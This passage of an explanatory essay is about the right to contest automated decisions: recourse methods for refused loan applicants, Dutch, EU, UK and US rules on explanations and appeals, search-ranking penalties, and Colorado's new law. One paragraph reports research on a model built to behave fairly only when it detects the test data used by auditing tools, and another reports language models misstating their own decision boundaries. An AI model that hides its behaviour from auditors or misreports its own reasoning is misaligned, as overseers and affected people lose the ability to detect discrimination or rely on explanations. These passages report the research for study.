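The 2017 method searches for the smallest change to the data that produces the result the applicant wants:

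Find the *x′* that minimises *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), raising *λ* until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*

Here *x* is the applicant's real data and *x′* is an altered version of it. The model gives the altered data a score of *f*(*x′*), and *y′* is the score she needs, which is 1.0 in the example. The number *λ* sets the penalty for missing that target. The last term, *d*(*x*, *x′*), is the distance between the real and altered data. To compare money with years, the authors divide each change by the amount that people typically differ:

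*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The symbol *k* stands for each feature in turn (income, missed payments, years at address), and Σ means to add up the results. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values for that feature and the median value.

The closest passing applicant on paper may be somebody the real applicant can never become. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu therefore turned the problem into a search for practical advice in 2019:

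Minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *h*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

The change to her data is *a*, and cost(*a*; *x*) is how hard that change would be for someone starting from *x*. The decision *h* is +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. *A*(*x*) is the set of changes available to her, so the programmer can exclude impossible ones such as becoming younger. For a linear formula like the lender's, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest change that would get her accepted or proves that there is none. The proof may be more valuable, since an auditor can use it before launch to count the people whom the system would refuse whichever available change they made.

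The table shows both methods applied to the applicant, assuming typical spreads of 10,000 in income, one missed payment, and two years at an address. It also assumes that each extra 10,000 of income takes her 4 units of effort and each year of staying at her address takes 3.

| Change | New score | Distance (2017 method) | Effort (2019 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 16,000 more | 1.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
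| Stay three more years | 1.1 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Earn 10,000 more and stay one more year | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Remove one missed payment | 1.0 | 1.0 | Ruled out |

The 2017 method picks the missed payment because it is the smallest change. The 2019 method's advice is to earn 16,000 more, because nobody can go back and make a payment on time. That is good advice if the record is right. But if the lender wrongly recorded one of the payments, she should have passed, and following the advice could take her years to make up for the lender's mistake. She would need an appeal to get the record corrected, while earning more only helps her with a new application.

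So a method built to give realistic advice can hide the best grounds for a challenge, including discrimination. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish case in which a man asked why software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. A sensible programmer would exclude both changes from *A*(*x*) as impossible, and the man would then have received advice about his income instead of evidence of discrimination.

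A lender could avoid this by running a second search that leaves out everything the applicant could do and looks instead for recorded facts that would reverse the decision if they were wrong. The letter could then say, "We counted two missed payments, and with one you would have passed. Please check." The extra search would cost the lender very little. A legal duty to provide any true counterfactual would not produce such a letter, because there are usually several and the firm can choose the one about the applicant's income.

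### Why the advice may not work

Both formulas let one number change while the others stay the same, which rarely happens in people's lives. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 16,000 more, but in another city. Her years at her current address fall to zero, her score is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed 22,000 more. In 2021 Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera proposed searching over actions instead, using equations that describe how each feature affects the others. This can also make the advice easier to follow, for instance if a higher salary raises someone's savings without further effort.

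But lenders seldom know those equations. Karimi and other colleagues showed in 2020 that without them, nobody can guarantee that an action will work. A lender that knows only that income and savings tend to rise together cannot tell an applicant whether raising one will raise the other.

Good advice can also become outdated. Suppose the applicant finds better-paid work without moving, but the lender has meanwhile retrained its model and cut the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.4. With 46,000 she now scores 1.84 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.54. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even methods that account for cause and effect can fail over time unless the world stays statistically the same. Methods designed to withstand changes in the model also have problems. They often include a safety margin, so people who follow the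 advice must do more than the current model requires.

A lender could solve part of this by contract, promising to honour its advice for a year as shops honour a quoted price for a month. It would then make some loans that score as too risky under its new model, which gives it a reason to advise carefully. Without such a promise, the applicant bears the whole risk of a change that only the lender controls.

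Sometimes the explanation misdescribes the model. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that estimate how much each factor contributed to a result. Both feed a model altered data and record how its output changes. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but not when it detected the artificial data, so the tools could miss the discrimination. A firm would have to be dishonest to do this, and an auditor who tests the model on realistic cases has a better chance of catching it.

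Language models can give wrong explanations even when nobody is cheating. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. The alterations usually worked but were much larger than necessary, so an applicant who relied on one would do far more than she had to. When asked for the smallest alteration that would work, the models typically changed too little and the prediction stayed the same, so an applicant who relied on that answer would be refused again. The firm can easily detect this second error by running the altered data through the model before sending the letter.

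Firms often worry more about gaming. Once the applicant knows that years at an address count, she might give her mother's address, where she lived for four years, and score 1.1 without being any more likely to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many people follow such advice and the lender then retrains its model. If they change things that correlate with repayment but don't cause it, those things stop predicting repayment, and the new model may reject people who did what the old one required. The paper recommends limiting advice to the causes of repayment.

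That is a good rule for advice but hard to follow, because finding the causes of repayment is much harder than predicting it. The rule is also a reason for lenders to rely less on factors they are afraid to disclose. The risk of gaming is no reason for a lender to hide the number of missed payments on file, since an applicant who gets a false one removed makes the score more accurate.

### The Dutch draft guidance

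In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining solely automated decisions under the GDPR. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the guidance distinguishes two duties. Before deciding, a firm should tell everyone in general terms how the process works, including the kinds of data it may use and how much weight each factor carries overall. After deciding, if a person asks, the firm should give her the data it used about her, the weight of each factor in her case, and any scores or categories produced along the way. It normally has a month to reply and can take up to two more if the case is complex.

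In the loan example, this would show the applicant that two missed payments had lowered her score by 1.6 points. She would learn both the error and how much it mattered, which she could not learn from the American notice or from a counterfactual about her income. The draft reconciles this much detail with the Court's demand for brevity by recommending that explanations come in layers. The person first sees the decision, her rights and the most relevant data, and can click through to the rest.

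The draft is also strict about wording. It cites an Amsterdam ruling that "may", "could" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. It rejects a letter saying that an applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and recommends one saying that the size of the loan she requested had the greatest effect. The second letter is better, but she still cannot tell from it whether asking for €1,000 less would have been enough.

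The authority is more sceptical of explanation techniques than many software vendors are. According to PPC Land, it cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected. Firms may therefore need to supplement counterfactuals and tools such as SHAP with further information. The authority considers no technique sufficient for the most opaque models, and it tells firms to establish before deployment whether they will be able to explain their decisions at all. It also does not accept a language model's explanation of its own output. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 may answer "3" and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but does not describe how the system produced it.

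Taken seriously, this would stop firms from letting language models refuse people on their own. One objection is that an opaque model may make fewer mistakes, so without it some applicants would be wrongly refused loans, even if they were told why. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for structured records such as credit files, simple models often do about as well as opaque ones. The objection is stronger where software has to judge text or images.

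Under the draft, a firm can shorten an explanation to protect trade secrets or prevent gaming, but it can't withhold the explanation entirely. It has to point to a specific risk, explain as much as it can, and tell the person that it has held something back, why it did so, and that she can complain to the authority or go to court. A lender worried about false addresses could perhaps withhold the exact weight it gives to years at an address, but it would struggle to justify withholding the payment record. The consultation closed on May 26, and the authority planned to publish the guidance later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a conference workshop on the draft.

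### What BEUC wants from Article 86

BEUC wants official guidelines that would make Article 86 useful for enforcement. It wants firms to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help the many people who do not know they can ask. A firm that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. That would be especially useful while the starting date is in doubt, because an applicant could at least find out whether the lender was relying on the postponement, the age of its software, or something else. But the article gives a right to "obtain" an explanation, and guidelines cannot easily turn that into a duty to send one unasked. BEUC accepts that the EU may have to change the law if guidelines are not enough.

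Its most ambitious proposal is to link explanations to complaints. A person would first ask the deployer for an explanation. If the answer suggested a breach of the AI Act, she could complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products are safe and lawful. BEUC wants the explanation to contain enough information for her to recognise breaches such as biased data, poor testing or a lack of human oversight.

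The applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment can spot the error in seconds, but she cannot tell from that file whether the lender tested its model properly, and an explanation letter long enough to show her would not be concise. An authority or a consumer group that collected hundreds of explanations could do much more with them. A market surveillance authority can order changes to the software or fine the firm, but it does not decide loan applications, so the applicant still needs someone at the lender with the power to reverse her refusal.

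## Why a ranking or a demotion is hard to appeal

A search engine has only one first place for each query, so moving one website up means moving another down, whereas a lender that wrongly refused someone can correct the mistake by making one more loan. The owner of a demoted site may also find nothing to dispute, because all the facts the software used about the site can be correct.

### Three ways to fall

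A search engine scores each page for a query and sorts the pages by score. Real engines combine a great many signals, but two are enough to show the difficulty. In an interview that the US Justice Department used in its antitrust case against Google, one of the company's engineers described a score for how well a page matches the query and another for how trustworthy it is, which stays largely the same from one query to the next. A simplified version looks like this:

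Score = (*w* × relevance + (1 − *w*) × trust) × *p*

The weight on relevance is *w*, and *p* is a penalty that equals 1 for a site in good standing. Suppose site A is a specialist's blog that answers the query closely but has little reputation, and site B is a well-known site with a vaguer answer.

| Site | Relevance | Trust | Score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
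|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The first set of weights ranks A first. If the engineers decide that people need more trustworthy results and adopt the second set, B overtakes A, although neither site has changed. A's owner could check all four numbers about the two sites and find them accurate. A leads whenever *w* is above 0.625, but no fact about A shows that *w* should be that high. The engineers can test which weights satisfy more users across millions of queries, but A may still be the better answer to this particular query.

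A member of staff could also decide that A breaks the search engine's rules and set *p* at 0.5, which would cut its score from 0.75 to about 0.38. Google calls this a manual action. Or a classifier, a program trained on examples to recognise spam, could rate A as 80% likely to be spam and apply the same penalty automatically. A's owner can dispute the penalty in both cases because a person can judge whether the site is spam by looking at it, but looking at the site doesn't help anyone decide what the weights should be.

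To a site owner, a manual penalty, a spam update and a broad ranking change all look like a drop in visitors. In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) points out that site owners already struggle to tell manual penalties from the effects of general updates. In March 2026 Google released a spam update three days before a broad change to its ranking, so an owner whose traffic fell that week could easily have blamed the wrong one.

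The human standard of accountability does little to help A's owner challenge the weights. A supermarket manager who moves a brand of jam from eye level to the bottom shelf does not owe the jam maker an explanation. A penalty is different because it accuses the owner of breaking a rule. A manager who stopped stocking the jam because the maker had cheated would normally tell the maker why. The better argument for regulating the weights is that a website has few other ways to reach people who search, whereas the jam maker can sell to other supermarkets.

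### When one correction moves everybody else

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district was also reluctant to correct a score. It told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's report.

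The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith wrote that this showed the "house-of-cards fragility" of the system, and he let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The district settled in October, before the trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

Because the scores were linked, one teacher's wrong data may have distorted her colleagues' scores too. The district had treated these links as a reason to leave mistakes alone, but they are a better reason to look for mistakes. Recalculating the scores was expensive, largely because of the district's contract with SAS. A search engine company recalculates its rankings all the time, so it could not give expense as an excuse.

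England had a harder version of the problem in 2020, when the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then estimated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from its results in earlier years, and assigned those grades in rank order. If the formula gave a class only four A grades, the pupil ranked fifth got a B however good her work was, and she could get an A only if a pupil above her lost one.

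Ofqual's method lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. A school could appeal if it had sent in the wrong data, but a pupil could not appeal on the grounds that her teachers had ranked her too low. On August 17, four days after the results came out, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from 25% in 2019, and universities had many more qualified applicants than they had planned for.

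Ministers could do this because they could create more A grades. Nobody can create more first places in a list of search results, so restoring one site pushes others down, but that is a poor reason to leave a wrongful penalty in place. If Google corrects a mistaken penalty by moving a site from 30th place back to third, 27 other sites each slip by one place, and most of them will never notice. The site that drops from third to fourth may lose real money, but it held third place only because of the mistake. Displacement is a much better objection to letting individual site owners reopen the ranking weights, because any change to the weights reorders the results of a huge number of queries.

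### Google's rule against borrowed reputations

Google's site reputation abuse policy, introduced in March 2024, prohibits sites from publishing other people's content mainly to let it benefit from the host's ranking. Kirkwood (2025), in *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy*, quotes Google's example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its pages. Readers think they are dealing with the respected website, and Google's software ranks the pages as if they were that website's own. In November 2024 Google widened the policy so that a host's close involvement in producing the content was no longer a defence.

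The penalties publishers object to are manual actions, which a human reviewer applies to a particular site (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its service for website owners. The owner can then submit a reconsideration request, arguing that the reviewer was wrong or showing that the offending pages have changed. Until August 2026, Google's own staff made the final decision. A request also cannot change the policy or guarantee that readers will return once Google lifts the penalty.

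Kirkwood reports an example from Richard Reeves, who runs a British trade association for online publishers. One publisher replaced its outside coupon suppliers with its own staff as soon as Google announced the policy, but it still received a manual penalty, and its coupon traffic never recovered. Reeves also complained that Google counts freelancers as third parties, so publishers cannot tell how many they may use, or for how long, before Google regards the arrangement as normal. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants in the EU case, accused Google of penalising rival coupon pages and then launching its own coupon service.

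These accounts come from people with money at stake, and Reeves did not name the coupon publisher. If he is right, though, the publisher's reconsideration request had little chance of succeeding. Its staff now produced the pages, but the wider policy also depended on why the pages existed, and a reviewer's opinion about someone's purpose is hard to disprove.

Google replies that the policy protects people who search. The policy also serves honest competitors. An independent coupon site that has spent ten years earning its reputation loses visitors when a newspaper rents its name to a coupon company.

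### The EU investigation

On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on the largest platforms (Pingen, *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, 2026). The DMA requires Google to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking and to businesses' access to its search engine. The Commission wrote that the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money (quoted in JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

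Google offered concessions in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). On August 28, it gave site owners two days' notice of a change set out in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since August 30, manual actions under the policy have not affected results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of its site so that it ranks on its own "over time". Penalties continue as before outside the area, so the same page can now rank differently depending on where the reader is.

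The formula above can show the effect of separation. Suppose a newspaper's coupon page has a relevance of 0.7 and is given the newspaper's trust of 0.9, when its trust on its own would be only 0.2. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Treatment of the coupon page | Calculation | Score | Place against A (0.75) and B (0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 + 0.27 | 0.76 | First |
| Manual action, with *p* at 0.5 | 0.76 × 0.5 | 0.38 | Third |
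| Separation | 0.49 + 0.06 | 0.55 | Third |

Both remedies lower the page by two places, but if it were competing with a longer list of weaker sites, it would rank higher after separation than after a penalty. Rijo describes separation as the withdrawal of a subsidy, which is fair if the page earned none of the newspaper's trust. If the newspaper's staff wrote the page and checked every coupon, it deserved some of that trust, and 0.2 may be too low.

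Separation may also be harder to challenge. Google still notifies owners of a manual action and lets them request reconsideration, and "eligible" sites can afterwards take a dispute to mediation, in which an outsider helps the two sides reach an agreement. In its announcement, Google does not define "eligible" or promise to tell owners when it has separated a section or how much trust the section kept. An owner who persuades a mediator that the manual action was wrong will presumably want the separation undone too, but will find it difficult to check whether Google has undone it.

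A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy", according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), but Google wrote that it remained committed to the policy and had only adjusted how it enforced it. Google's description is more accurate. The Commission also said it would monitor the new arrangement for compliance with the DMA, so its statement did not formally close the case. The Commission had aimed to finish the investigation within 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026.

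ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* criticises the result, arguing that the policy generally left clearly labelled advertising alone, that weakening it could bring more spam into European search results, and that Google gave way because it was threatened with an enormous fine. The claim about the fine is hard to dispute. The claim about spam is only partly right, because a casino page that Google separates from a medical website no longer benefits from the website's reputation. But Google says only that it "may" separate a section, and gives no timetable, so some pages could keep benefiting for months.

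### What a demoted post gets under European law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts other people's content to explain why it removed or demoted something if it did so because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The explanation must cover the facts, the rule applied, whether software made or helped to make the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and software alone may not settle them.

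A user who loses a complaint to the platform, or who does not want to complain there first, can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. If she loses, she does not have to cover the platform's share unless she acted in obvious bad faith. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and a user whose post stays demoted can still go to court.

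Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student, took the social network X to court over a restriction on his account. In October 2023, X's software had reduced the account's visibility after he posted about an EU proposal on child sexual abuse material, and X did not tell him. People call this shadow banning, because the user can keep posting without realising that few others see the posts. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to give him a clear and specific statement of reasons. In a separate judgment the same week, it held that the restriction was a solely automated decision that significantly affected him, so Article 22 of the GDPR also applied.

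The ruling helps people whose posts a classifier flags, but it would not have helped Mekić if X had decided to show everyone fewer posts about politics. Article 17 covers demotions for illegal content or a breach of the platform's rules, and a change in ranking weights involves neither. For such changes, the Act requires platforms only to publish the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance.

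Article 17 also may not help the owner of a demoted website. The duty falls on companies that store information at a user's request, whereas a search engine mostly collects pages that their owners have published elsewhere. The Act leaves the legal category of search engines to be decided case by case.

Another EU law, the platform-to-business regulation, has required search engines since July 2020 to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance. If a search engine removes a site or changes its position because a third party complained, the site's owner can inspect the complaint. The regulation does not require companies to disclose their algorithms, or anything that would with reasonable certainty let people manipulate the results. It also gives marketplace sellers and app developers, but not site owners, the right to reasons if a platform restricts them,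 an internal complaints system and access to mediation.

The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025, arguing that the Digital Services Act and the DMA cover most of the same subjects. A February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU would keep the articles on restrictions, complaints and enforcement until the end of 2032, partly because the EU's directive on platform work refers to some of them. The draft would not keep the article on ranking. Losing that article would make little difference to sites that depend on Google, since the DMA has its own rule on ranking. It could matter for Microsoft's Bing, which the Commission decided in 2024 not to bring under the DMA.

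### Britain's ranking rules for Google

Britain has written the most detailed rules on search ranking so far. In June 2026 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed requirements on Google alone. Google has until December 17, 2026, to comply with the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It must rank unpaid results, including those within its AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a site advertises with Google, keeps its content out of Google's AI products or has exercised its legal rights against the company. At least in law, a site owner can therefore complain without risking her site's ranking.

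Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers could act on, and at least 15 business days' notice of a significant change that Google can explain but publishers cannot act on. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets out the reasons for the rules, puts the site reputation abuse policy in the first group. A shift in weights like the one that hurt site A would probably belong in the second. Its owner would learn three weeks ahead that Google planned to favour trustworthy sites, but not which signals Google uses to measure trust, because the CMA does not expect Google to disclose them.

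A site owner who receives a manual action can ask for reconsideration, and the CMA expects a substantive reply within 14 business days. Several publishers also wanted an independent appeal. The CMA granted this only for sites that Google's staff have removed entirely from the search index. A site that falls from first place to four hundredth has no such right, even though almost nobody will see it there. The Digital Services Act treats removal and demotion alike on the platforms it covers.

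| Why it fell | Post on a large platform in the EU | Website in Google Search in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Staff penalised it | Reasons, a complaint and an outside dispute body | A substantive reply from Google; an outside body only if the site is out of the index |
| A classifier penalised it | The same | No right to individual reconsideration |
| The weights changed | A public description of the main parameters | Advance notice, if the change is material |

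The gap in the middle row is the hardest to defend. A classifier can penalise a thousand sites in the time a reviewer needs for one, and the accusation is of the same kind. The rule requires Google's staff to answer for their own mistakes but not for their software's, whereas one might expect a regulator worried about automation to do the reverse. The rule could also give Google a reason to replace manual actions with automated ones, although it already had plenty of others.

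Google must report to the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain about a material change within 30 business days of the end of its UK rollout. Complaints must concern harm to a market, and the CMA's *Interpretative notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude feedback that is only about one publisher's place relative to another's. Google had warned that it might otherwise have to log every complaint about every change in ranking. The exclusion makes sense, because any change in ranking moves some publishers down. But a niche with only 20 independent sites could lose all of them without reaching the threshold. The CMA can take up such a case on its own initiative if it hears about it.

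### Rankings as protected opinion

American law gives the owner of a demoted site very little recourse. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank of Search King, an Oklahoma company that arranged advertising on highly ranked websites. PageRank was Google's score for a page's importance, based on the links pointing to it. Search King sued, alleging that Google had done this to damage its business. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003. It held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, which nobody could prove false, and that the First Amendment protects it.

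The reasoning fits the two-site example well, because no evidence could show that 0.7 is the true weight for relevance, just as none could show that a critic has ranked two restaurants in the wrong order. It fits penalties less well, because a penalty can depend on a question of fact, such as whether a site has copied its text from elsewhere, and a reviewer can get that wrong. Still, in 2017 another federal court relied on the First Amendment to reject a claim by e-ventures, a firm whose 231 websites Google had removed from its results as spam.

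Courts sometimes treat a label differently from a demotion. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a software company to sue a competitor whose security program had labelled its products "malicious" and a "threat", because those words could be false statements of fact. The company could point to the labels, which customers had seen on their screens. When a search engine silently moves a site to the fourth page of results, the owner has no statement to prove false.

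Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives search engines and platforms a second defence. They are generally not liable as publishers of content that other people provide, and courts have often treated choices about where to display that content as part of publishing. The section also protects good-faith decisions to restrict material the company considers objectionable. Federal antitrust law still applies to rankings, but a small website can rarely afford an antitrust case.

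In 2021, Florida passed a law requiring large platforms to explain each decision to remove or shadow ban a user's post. One appeals court thought this would burden platforms too heavily, while another upheld a similar Texas requirement. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set both rulings aside because the lower courts had not considered the full range of activities the laws covered. The majority said that choosing and ordering other people's posts is expressive activity that the First Amendment protects, but left open whether this protection extends to software that responds only to how users behave. Colorado's new law on automated decisions does not cover search or content moderation.

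American courts are in a sense judging Google's rankings by the standard they apply to people. A newspaper editor who ranks one restaurant above another owes neither a hearing, and the courts treat Google the same way. The comparison is weakest on market share. A restaurant that gets a bad review in one newspaper can hope for a better one in another, but in 2024 a federal judge found that Google handled nearly 90% of American search queries and had an unlawful monopoly.

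### Whether reasons help spammers

Google and other companies object that the more they reveal about rankings, the easier it becomes to cheat. Google's own history is good evidence for this. Links had been a useful sign of quality partly because few people had a reason to fake them. From 2000, Google's browser toolbar showed users the approximate PageRank of each page they visited. Website owners began paying for links from pages with high scores, and Search King made money in that market. Google stopped displaying the score in 2016.

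The danger of explaining a decision depends on what the company reveals. Telling the coupon publisher "pages 12 to 40 exist mainly to exploit your site's reputation" gives a spammer almost no useful information, and Google already sends notices of manual actions to real spammers. Telling everyone that the classifier ignores sites with fewer than 30 outside pages would lead many publishers to stop at 29. Companies sometimes use the risk of revealing such thresholds to avoid telling a publisher which pages broke the rules and why.

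To deal with spammers, the Digital Services Act exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from the duty to give reasons, but the platform decides which posts belong in that category. A shop that a classifier has wrongly identified as a spammer may therefore get no explanation. The platform must still accept a complaint from the shop, but the owner first has to realise that something has happened.

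One reply to the objection is confidential review, in which the company shows its evidence to a regulator, court or other reviewer and the owner learns only the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union prescribed something similar for trade secrets in the Austrian credit case. The British rules use it to a limited extent. If Google withholds commercially sensitive information about a material change, it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA's notes impose no such duty when Google withholds information because it could help people manipulate results. The CMA can still demand that information, but it first has to know that something was withheld.

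A reviewer can sometimes judge whether a classifier has wrongly penalised a site by comparing the site with the published policy, without knowing the secret details of how the classifier works. The reviewer's accuracy matters a great deal, however, because most penalised sites probably deserve the penalty. Suppose Google penalises 1,000 sites, of which 950 are spam and 50 are honest, and all of them appeal. A reviewer who is wrong about one site in ten restores 45 honest sites and 95 spam sites. One who is wrong about one in a hundred restores nearly all the honest sites and only nine or ten spam sites. A modest fee, refunded to anyone who wins, would discourage many of the spammers from appealing.

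Even appeal results given without reasons can reveal how reviewers decide. A spammer with 500 slightly different sites could appeal for all of them and compare the results to work out what the reviewers will accept. Limiting the number of appeals and checking who owns each site would make this harder, without affecting a newspaper that appeals once.

Google could also publish the details of a signal a year after it stopped using it, when they would be much less useful to spammers. Researchers could then check whether the signal had favoured Google's own services, and a wronged site owner might have evidence for a claim. But a site that normally earns €10,000 a month and has lost 60% of its visitors would have lost about €72,000 by then and might have closed. Some signals also stay in use for decades, so Google might never publish their details.

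Independent reviewers could examine the weights, which can't be done well in an individual appeal. They could rerun a sample of old queries with the old and new weights to see who gained and who lost. If the new weights had moved Google's own coupon service up and every rival down, the reviewers could ask the engineers for the test results that justified the change. The CMA initially proposed an independent audit of Google's ranking processes, and several publishers supported it. Google called the audit unnecessary and offered to conduct its own. The CMA settled for an implementation plan and regular reports from Google, but kept the power to commission an outside expert if it becomes suspicious.

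## What laws now require of a human reviewer

A management company can promise a refused tenant that "a member of our team will look at your case" even if that person knows nothing about the software and has no power to change the result. Several legislatures and regulators have recently tried to define what a useful review requires.

"The Right to Contest AI" (2021), by the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, did much to shape the American case for a right to contest automated decisions. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, which examine a system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argued that people should also be able to challenge a decision about themselves, including one by a private firm.

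### How detailed the right should be

Kaminski and Urban compared existing systems for challenging decisions. They asked whether the law sets out the procedure in detailed rules or a broad standard, and whether it also gives people substantive rights.

American law sets detailed rules for disputing credit card charges. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR instead sets a broad standard. Article 22 includes a right to contest a decision but does not list the evidence a reviewer must consider.

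A customer can easily tell whether a card company has missed a deadline, but a company could meet every deadline and still reject every complaint. A broad standard works better in unusual cases, but the firm interprets it first, and most people never challenge that interpretation.

Legislators also have to decide how formal the procedure should be. A hearing with witnesses and a neutral judge would probably catch more mistakes than an exchange of emails, but nobody would hold one over a €10 phone contract. The card dispute is informal and still works fairly well, largely because the customer keeps her money until it ends, whereas a refused tenant has no such protection while she complains.

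### When Colorado's law applies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, contains an unusually full definition of human review. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new act drops the old one's requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. Colorado has given up much of its system-wide regulation but kept individual rights, the reverse of the pattern that Kaminski and Urban criticised.

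Colorado's act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A landlord whose clerk reads every file is still covered if the software's score affected the result, whereas under Article 22 of the GDPR a firm can avoid coverage by showing that a person played a real part in the decision.

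A firm may argue that its clerk would have refused the applicant anyway. Draft rules that the state's attorney general issued in October address this argument by presuming that the software influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". A good reviewer will often agree with good software, so his correct decisions would often trigger the presumption.

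The firm can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. The firm has the records to do this, as Uber did in Amsterdam, and the applicant has none.

As Crenshaw describes the draft, a firm can also rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applies a hard cut-off. This makes sense for a rule such as "no grants to households earning over $75,000", where the software only compares two numbers. It would not make sense for the tenant's cut-off of 450, because the software produced the number that fell below it. If the final rules don't distinguish between these two kinds of cut-off, the management company could escape the act by applying its cut-off to everyone.

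The act also has large exclusions:

- It does not cover search or content moderation, so it gives nothing to the owner of a demoted website.
- It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out platform drivers who are independent contractors. It also excludes technology for fraud prevention.
- Health insurers and hospitals are largely exempt because federal health privacy law covers them, except when they make decisions about employment or, with some lighter duties, financial assistance. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation must look elsewhere for a review.

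### What the tenant would learn

A firm must tell people that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is bad for someone, the firm has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain that person's rights and how to find out the software's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used.

The attorney general's August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require firms to give specific reasons, and "internal standards or policies" would not count as one. If a score was a principal reason, the firm would have to disclose it, along with the personal data behind it and any fact that led to automatic refusal. An email that followed these rules would tell the tenant that she scored 412, needed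 450 and had an eviction on file, and she would spot the mistake at once.

But she might not get that email. The August draft contains an exception for firms that must already send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers refusals based on screening reports. Those firms would only have to add information about the software, its data sources and the applicant's rights. So the management company could leave out the detailed reasons, and the tenant would have to ask for her data. The exception avoids duplicate letters, but it lets firms omit the reasons in the kind of case where a stranger's court record is most likely to turn up.

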